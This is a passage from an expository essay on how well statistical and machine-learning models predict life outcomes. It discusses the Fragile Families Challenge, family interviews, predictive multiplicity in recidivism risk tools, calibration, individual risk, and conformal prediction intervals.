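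Sara McLanahan, who helped organize the challenge, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Both explanations concern the Bayes error. A third explanation is that the teams had too few families to learn from, which would be learning error.

### Why agreement among 160 models is weak evidence

Salganik and colleagues found that the submissions predicted one another much better than they predicted the actual outcomes. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the outcomes. Combining many submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. In the interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik speculated from the agreement among submissions that no method would do much better with the same data and task.

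That may well be true, but the same data means the same limited number of families. Agreement would be good evidence of a low learning error only if the models made independent mistakes. Suppose two models each have a learning error of $L$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their deviations from the best possible prediction, counting any shared bias. The average squared distance between their predictions is

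$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}_1-\hat{f}_2)^2\big]=2L(1-\rho)$$

The distance is small if both models are close to the best prediction, but also if they are far from it in the same direction.

The 160 models could be expected to make similar mistakes because they were all trained on the same families, only 1,165 of which had a recorded GPA. Grades might depend partly on a combination of two features, such as a kind of support that helps only children in a certain kind of school. The 12,942 features form about 84 million pairs, so a statistical test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would pass about 84,000 irrelevant pairs. Methods careful enough to avoid these false positives would ignore nearly all pairs, including the real one, so their predictions would agree.

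In the challenge, the size of the error also depended much more on the family than on the method. Salganik and colleagues note that the hardest cases to predict were usually far from the average, such as children with very low grades. This follows almost automatically when all the models predict values close to the average. If they all predict a GPA between 2.7 and 3.1, they will all be close for a child who gets 2.9 and far off for one who gets 1.0, whether or not the survey contained some sign of the low grades.

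Measuring the Bayes error directly would require observing how much outcomes vary among many people with identical values on every feature. This is easy with two or three features, but Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if every feature in the challenge had only two possible values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A more practical check is to retrain the models on samples of increasing size. If accuracy is still rising at the largest sample, more families would help. If it has levelled off, the models may be at their limit, or they may need vastly more data to find complicated patterns.

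### Interviews with 40 families

Lundberg and colleagues instead asked families what had happened. They focused on grades and used predictions from the most accurate model in the challenge, considering only children whose data had not been used to train it. They divided these children into three groups by predicted GPA and, within each group, mainly chose children whose grades were much better or much worse than predicted. They also included some well-predicted children for comparison. The families came from three cities.

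Sixteen researchers carried out 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, usually speaking to the young adult and the main caregiver separately. Each interview had two interviewers. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which reduced the temptation to steer the story towards an explanation. The other knew the grades and asked further questions at the end.

The researchers identified three sources of Bayes error in these accounts: events after the survey at age nine, circumstances that the survey could have recorded but didn't, and circumstances that it recorded imperfectly. The table gives four of their cases. Bella's grades come from Salganik and Edin.

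| Child | Predicted GPA | Actual GPA | What the interviews revealed | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father died and her mother became depressed | Later event |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement for a term and often played video games | Later event |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbor got her ready for school, and relatives gave her family a home and her mother a job | Not recorded |
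| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out | Recorded too coarsely |

At age nine, Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the most negative of the four answers, so a model could not distinguish her from children who were merely distant from their mothers.

These sources of error have different remedies. A more detailed questionnaire at age nine might have improved the predictions for Lola and Hennessey. A survey at age 14 could have recorded the death of Bella's father, which happened after the age-nine questionnaire. Charles's grades recovered when his mother stopped letting him study in the basement, but the survey asked only about the most recent term. An average over several years would probably have been easier to predict, even with the same features and model.

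We cannot tell from the scores why a prediction was wrong. An actual GPA of 1.50 against a predicted 3.06 adds the same amount to the total error whether a parent died, a question was too vague or the model missed a pattern in the data. In the interviews, Lundberg and colleagues heard about help that mattered in individual cases, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a boy who loved fitness. They did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A survey that covered everything of this kind would need an enormous number of questions, most of them irrelevant to most families.

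The interviews can't show how much of the error comes from each source, because the researchers interviewed only 40 families and chose mostly extreme cases. It is also easy to find an explanation for bad grades after the fact. Some children who lose a parent continue to do well at school, and the interviews don't show how common this is. The lead interviewer didn't know the grades, but this only partly helps, because the young adults did. The interviews also can't prove that an error was unavoidable, since Hennessey's survey answers may have contained other warning signs that a model trained on more families would have used.

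### More families or more questions

Lundberg and colleagues show that the effect of more data on a model's accuracy depends on the kind of data added.

| Change | Bayes error | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| More families | Stays the same | Falls |
| More features | Falls or stays the same | May rise |
| More of both | Falls or stays the same | May rise or fall |

Adding features can increase learning error because the model has to estimate more patterns from the same families. Expert knowledge could help, but only if it narrowed the search a lot. Even if an expert chose the 1,000 most relevant features and allowed only simple effects and combinations of two, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone yet knows enough about the course of people's lives to narrow the search much further.

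Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that a single missing feature was unlikely to make a huge difference, since going from four features to about 13,000 had helped so little. This is a reasonable guess about small additions to the survey. The limited improvement is weaker evidence about how much information the 13,000 features already contain, because extracting that information may take far more than 4,000 families. Salganik was unsure what effect adding families would have, and pointed out that it is hard to keep even 4,000 involved for so long.

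The Dutch fertility challenge, PreFer, offers a way to study this trade-off. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) explains that participants use two data sources to predict who will have a child. The LISS panel, a survey running since 2007, can include questions about people's plans and values. The Dutch population registers cover far more people but don't record what they want or believe. If models trained on the registers did much better than models trained on the survey, large numbers of cases would seem to matter more than detailed questions, at least for this outcome. The opposite result would suggest that people's intentions contain information that no amount of register data can replace.

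New kinds of input may also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used language models to extract information from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The essays predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. This suggests ordinary writing contains useful information that standard questionnaires miss. However, the Fragile Families data already included vocabulary and reading tests, so essays might have improved those predictions less.

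### Accuracy and $R^2$ are different scales

Other studies of life outcomes use different measures, so their results are easy to misread. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, depends heavily on how common the outcome is. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), 6% of the families in the challenge's training data had experienced an eviction, while 21% of caregivers had experienced a lay-off and 23% had taken part in job training. A rule that always predicts "no eviction" would be right about 94% of the time, but its $R^2$ would be about −0.06, because predicting a 6% risk for everyone has a lower squared error than predicting zero risk.

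Models with the same accuracy can have different $R^2$. Suppose half of the people in a test set die, and a model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. If it assigns everyone a risk of death of either 0% or 100%, its mean squared error is 0.22, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% for everyone, so its $R^2$ is 0.12. If it instead assigns risks of 22% and 78%, its yes-or-no predictions stay the same, but its error falls to about 0.17 and its $R^2$ rises to 0.31.

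A model of a rare event can also be useful despite a low $R^2$. A model that identifies a tenth of families as having a 22% risk of eviction, and the rest as having a risk of about 4%, would have an $R^2$ of only 0.05, the same as the best eviction score in the challenge. A charity with money to help one family in ten could still use it to reach more than a third of the families who would otherwise be evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish* therefore warns against comparing $R^2$ across the challenge's yes-or-no outcomes, which had different base rates and baselines of different quality.

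For a similar reason, poor predictions don't contradict the more than 750 journal articles that had used the Fragile Families data by 2020. Most social scientists study differences between groups. If two equally large groups of children differed by 0.3 grade points on average, a study of 1,000 children could detect the difference at more than seven standard errors. But knowing a child's group would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.05, because grades vary so much within each group. Salganik and colleagues suggest that one way to reconcile the poor predictions with the existing research is that description and causal explanation can produce understanding without accurate predictions for individuals. They also take seriously the possibility that researchers understand child development rather poorly.

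### Other life outcomes

Freiesleben and Zezulka review studies of other outcomes and find that most predictions, including those of repeat offending and long-term unemployment, are better than chance but not very accurate. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (2026), the best of several machine learning models predicted people's age at death with an $R^2$ of only 0.013. Most of its predictions were between 76 and 82, so it hardly distinguished people who died early from those who lived into their nineties. The models used mainly basic social and demographic information, and the low score may partly reflect how little health information they had.

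Savcisens and colleagues (2023) had much richer data. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on Danish labor and health records to predict who would die. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that it outperformed simpler models and was right about 78% of the time, which they consider a modest result. Whether it is modest depends on how many people in the test died. If half had died, 78% would be a considerable improvement on guessing, but if one in ten had died, predicting survival for everyone would have been right 90% of the time.

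Perdomo and colleagues (2025) report high accuracy in predicting which students will drop out of school. The same caution applies here, because most students stay. Dropping out may still be easier to predict than grades six years ahead if it usually follows a long period of absences and failed courses that schools have recorded.

The clearest exception is Zheng and Cheng (2025), who used the same measure as the Fragile Families Challenge. They predicted the logarithm of hourly wages for people in their forties with an $R^2$ of 0.53. Total income and employment status were much harder to predict for people of the same age. One plausible reason is that an hourly wage depends largely on occupation and experience, which change slowly by that age, while income also depends on how many hours someone works and whether they lose their job. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when an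 earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well, as with hourly wages, or when the prediction covers only a short time. They think such cases are unusual among the outcomes that matter to policymakers.

Outcomes for the families in the challenge were probably harder to predict than most, because these families were on average poorer than the US population and faced more uncertainty, and because adolescence is an unsettled time. After considering these limits, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor overall, especially for young people and marginalized groups, but they reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The evidence supports their conclusion about poor predictions well for surveys of a few thousand families. It is less convincing for large administrative records, where Lundberg and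 colleagues regard predictability as an open empirical question. Such records may cover millions of people, which would greatly reduce learning error, but they may lack the kind of information that mattered for Lola and Hennessey.

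## What a ranking says about a single case

A model with a good average score can be wrong about a particular person, even when the outcome is fairly predictable. Models with nearly equal scores can also give that person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A doctor or parole board acting on one prediction therefore needs to know more than the model's rank.

### Equal scores, different predictions

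Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases. Each is wrong on 10%, and exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so they can disagree on up to 20% of cases, which happens if they share no errors. More generally, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) show in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that if the best model has an error rate of $R$ and a competitor's is at most $\varepsilon$ higher, the two can disagree on at most a share $2R+\varepsilon$ of cases, so less accurate models can disagree more.

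In the hospital example, Ash was wrong about 180 of the 1,000 patients and Birch about 184, so they could disagree about as many as 364. Ash would then be right about 184 of those patients and Birch about 180. A nurse who always believed Ash, the higher-ranked model, would be right about 50.5% of those patients, hardly better than tossing a coin.

With more models, every prediction may depend on which model someone chooses. Marx and colleagues construct an example with 100 cases and four linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Each classifier is right on 75 cases and wrong on a different 25, so any two disagree on 50 cases, and no case gets the same prediction from all four.

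### How many people get conflicting predictions

Marx and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are in eight real datasets on whether people in the US justice system were arrested again or failed to appear in court. They first looked for the linear classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. Then, for each person, they searched for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction. If its error rate was within one percentage point of the best classifier's, they counted the person's prediction as dependent on the choice of model.

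The share of such people, called "ambiguity", ranged from 4% to 53%. It was 44% for the 5,380 people in a well-known dataset on COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending. Replacing the best classifier with a single competitor could change 17% of the predictions. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 73% for African Americans and 37% for white people.

Ambiguity is a worst-case measure, because it counts a person even if only one model gives a contrary prediction. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models with a standard method and varied only its settings, ambiguity was 10% on the same data that had given 44%. Ordinary retraining can reveal more ambiguity if developers also vary the training data. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) varied both settings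 and training data for decision trees on COMPAS data. They found an ambiguity of 48% with 500 trees, compared with 52% for a complete list of more than two million near-equal trees. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that chance events in training can produce ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy.

A person whom one model in a thousand classifies differently is in a better position than one on whom the models are evenly split. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with "self-consistency", the chance that two models from the same learning algorithm agree about a person. If a share $p$ of many models predict "yes", it is

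$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS training data. Self-consistency, the probability that two such models make the same prediction about a person, is 0.5 when the models split evenly and about 0.7 when they split 82 to 18. It was below 0.7 for about half of the people in the test set and close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter. For that quarter, the prediction depended almost entirely on which sample the model was trained on.

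Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less conflict among scoring rules for prisons in Catalonia. They built new rules from the records behind RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, and tested 78 rules with nearly equal accuracy on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen rules agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, although the rules gave very different weights to the same features.

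This result is consistent with the earlier ones. Singh and Castillo required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score and that error rates differ little between groups, which excludes many of the rules that Marx and colleagues would have counted. They also searched for a limited pool of rules, not for a contrary rule for each person. Still, their result shows that many good models can exist without severe conflict between them.

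Two rules can still agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose each is wrong on 35% of people, roughly the error rate of Singh and Castillo's basic scoring rule, and they disagree on 9%. Then both are wrong on $(35+35-9)/2=30.5\%$ of people, so checking only the cases where they disagree would miss most of their mistakes.

### What to do when models disagree

Cooper and colleagues let the models vote but make no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75. On Old Adult, a common dataset, the error rate was 8% for the people who received a prediction, compared with 17% for a single model. The error rate for the others would have been close to 40%. Someone still has to decide the cases without a prediction by another method, and on COMPAS such cases made up almost half of the total.

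Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 rules, following the legal principle that doubt should favor the accused. Compared with the basic scoring rule, this reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of the people who did not reoffend, but raised misses from 17% to 31% of those who did. Overall accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, which is weak support for the policy, because predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 71% of the time. The better argument for the policy is the moral one that if equally good models disagree about whether a prisoner is dangerous, the prisoner should not be harmed by an arbitrary choice between them.

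### Calibration

Many models give probabilities, which can conflict even when the models' yes-or-no predictions agree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two models classify every case identically, but one puts the risk for a certain case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

The usual check on probabilities is calibration. A model is calibrated if the event happens in 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Suppose two more models forecast the risk of return for the hospitals' 1,000 patients.

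| Patients | Number | Number who returned | First model's forecast | Second model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other recent hospital stay | 800 | 80 | 20% | 10% |
| Another recent hospital stay | 200 | 120 | 20% | 60% |

Both models are calibrated. The first gives everyone a 20% risk, and 200 of the 1,000 patients returned. The second has a better Brier score (0.12 against 0.16) because it separates patients with different risks, but its 60% for recently hospitalized patients is still an average. If 90 of the 100 who live alone returned, and 30 of the 100 who live with someone, a third model could give these groups 90% and 30% and also be calibrated. Calibrated models could therefore give a recently hospitalized patient who lives alone a risk of 20%, 60% or 90%.

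Stricter calibration tests can expose some uninformative forecasts. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every second day and a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain. The forecasts are calibrated over the whole year, but someone who checks only the odd-numbered days will find rain on all of them or none. The strictest test requires calibration on every subset of days that someone could choose in advance using the forecaster's information.

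Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass this strictest test, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run. This comes close to defining a correct probability for each case. But a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so the test doesn't determine the probability for any particular day. No general method is certain to produce forecasts that pass the test, either.

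### The reference class problem

Dawid asks how likely a man called Sam is to die within the next 12 months. An insurer could look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, among smokers of that age, or among smokers of that age who exercise. Sam belongs to all of these groups, and their death rates differ. The question of which group to use is what philosophers call the reference class problem.

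Using everything known about Sam does not solve the problem because nobody else is likely to match Sam on every feature, as with the families in the Fragile Families Challenge. A statistical model can still estimate Sam's risk by assuming that some features have similar effects on different people, but a model with other assumptions may give a different estimate.

Whether Sam lives or dies can't settle which risk was right. If one model gave a 5% risk of death and another 20%, Sam's death would favor the second but be compatible with both. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, describe a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. Researchers can estimate that average from many outcomes, but not the individual risks.

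Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. No record of the weather could show which world we live in.

Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks against which to judge a forecast, but does not want to abandon the idea of individual risk. If a forecaster's probabilities have matched the outcomes in many suitable groups of past cases, a parole board has some reason to trust the probability given for the next prisoner. That probability still depends on which information the forecaster uses. More detailed information could make it more specific to the prisoner, but would also leave fewer similar cases to check it against.

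### Reconciling two models

Roth and colleagues accept that individual probabilities are unknowable, but prove that when two models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. Their proof gives a procedure that uses the disagreement to find errors. Suppose models A and B forecast the risk of return for 10,000 new patients.

1. Find the patients for whom the forecasts differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 10 percentage points. Suppose there are 2,000.
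2. Separate the patients for whom A's forecast is higher from those for whom B's is higher. Suppose A's is higher for 1,200.
3. Compare the forecasts with the outcomes in each group. Among the 1,200, A's forecasts average 40% and B's 20%, but 25% of the patients returned.
4. Correct the model and group with the largest error, taking both the size of the group and the size of the gap into account. If that is A's error on the 1,200, lower A's forecast by 15 points for each of them.
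5. Repeat until the models differ by more than 10 points for only a small share of patients.

At least one model must be wrong in step 3, because the outcomes have only one average in each group and the two models' averages differ by more than 10 points. Each correction improves the Brier score of the model by

$$\mu\,\Delta^2$$

where $\mu$ is the group's share of all cases and $\Delta$ is the size of the correction. In the example, this is $0.12\times0.15^2=0.0027$. If the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of cases, the larger group contains at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases, and one model's average is off by at least $\varepsilon/2$. The best available correction therefore improves the score by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

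This is compatible with the experiments on predictive multiplicity, which compared models within a fixed class, such as linear classifiers. A corrected model may fall outside that class. Even when two linear classifiers are equally good and no linear classifier is better, their disagreement can be used to build a better model of another kind.

The procedure needs cases that neither model has trained on. Roth and colleagues call the number of cases needed "remarkably small" because it does not depend on how complex the models are. However, their formula gives about 800,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to guarantee that forecasts differ by more than 10 points for at most a tenth of people. This is a worst-case figure, but it suggests that a hospital with 1,000 test patients could not rely on the guarantee.

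Reconciled models can also agree and still be wrong. If both models gave every patient a 20% risk, they would agree from the start, and the procedure would never reveal that patients with another recent hospital stay return more often. Reconciliation can also leave some decisions in conflict, because forecasts of 49% and 51% are almost the same but fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom the models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else does not help him. The reply is that such cases are now rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts or to use the more favorable forecast.

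### Intervals that are right on average

Another approach is to give a range instead of a single prediction. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that holds for any model. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version, which a doctor could use to predict how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

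The doctor trains a model on some past patients and records the size of its errors on others, say 999 of them. For 95% coverage, the doctor takes the 950th smallest error. If it is 8 mmHg, each new patient's range is the model's prediction plus or minus 8 mmHg. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 999, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order of size, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950. A worse model gives wider ranges with the same 95% coverage.

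The coverage guarantee is an average over patients. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and coverage would still be 95%. A 24-year-old patient would want 95% coverage for people with exactly the same age, symptoms and medical history.

If the features are so detailed that an exact match has zero probability, no method can guarantee each patient a useful range that contains the true outcome with 95% probability, unless we make further assumptions. For any patient and any possible outcome, such as a drop of 100 mmHg, we can imagine a world that differs from ours only in that patients almost identical to this one always have that outcome. If that group is small enough, the past data will almost certainly contain none of them, so the data will look the same in both worlds. A method that works in every world must therefore include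 100 mmHg in this patient's range at least 95% of the time. The same is true of every other value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states a formal theorem that each possible outcome must be in each patient's range with at least the promised probability. For a numerical outcome, the average length of the range is then infinite.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A doctor can meet this guarantee by using 99.5% ranges for everyone, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of its members. But these ranges may be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

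The doctor can get useful guarantees by naming a limited set of groups in advance, such as age bands, if there are enough past patients in each. The doctor can also assume that similar patients have similar ranges of outcomes, which rules out the strange world in the argument. With enough data, coverage then approaches 95% for each kind of patient. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews newer methods that improve coverage for different kinds of patients in practice but still guarantee only average coverage.

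### From many cases to one

To support a claim about one patient, a hospital needs more than a ranking. It needs a probability or a range for that patient, and evidence that such forecasts have matched the outcomes in groups of medically similar patients. It also has to argue that the patient has no important feature that the model ignores, such as a rare illness. That argument has to come from knowledge of the patient and the disease, not from scores.

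The hospital should also check whether models that perform about equally well make the same prediction for the patient. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose reporting a "conflict ratio", the share of these models whose prediction differs from the majority's. If 20 of 100 models predict that a patient will return and 80 predict the opposite, the ratio is 0.2. They argue that this could help developers meet a provision of the EU's AI Act that calls for information on a high-risk system's "degrees of accuracy for specific persons". The Act does not specify how to measure this. A high ratio is a good reason to involve a human expert, but a ratio of zero may only mean that the developers trained too few different models, or that all of them make the same mistake.

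An average is often enough for a decision that covers many people. An insurer with 10,000 customers who each have a 2% chance of making a claim can expect about 200 claims, usually within 14 of that number, provided that no single disaster affects many customers at once. It does not need to know which customers will make them. A hospital can likewise choose a model for its telephone calls by weighing how many patients each model would miss against how many needless calls it would lead to, if future patients resemble the test patients.

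Even then, the hospital should check whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group, as they could with the patients under 25. Replacing Ash with Birch might hardly change the total cost but could change which patients get a call. This matters little if a call is a minor convenience, but much more when a parole board uses a model. A prisoner kept in prison because of one model's prediction, when an equally accurate model would have supported release, has a fair complaint however accurate the model is on average.
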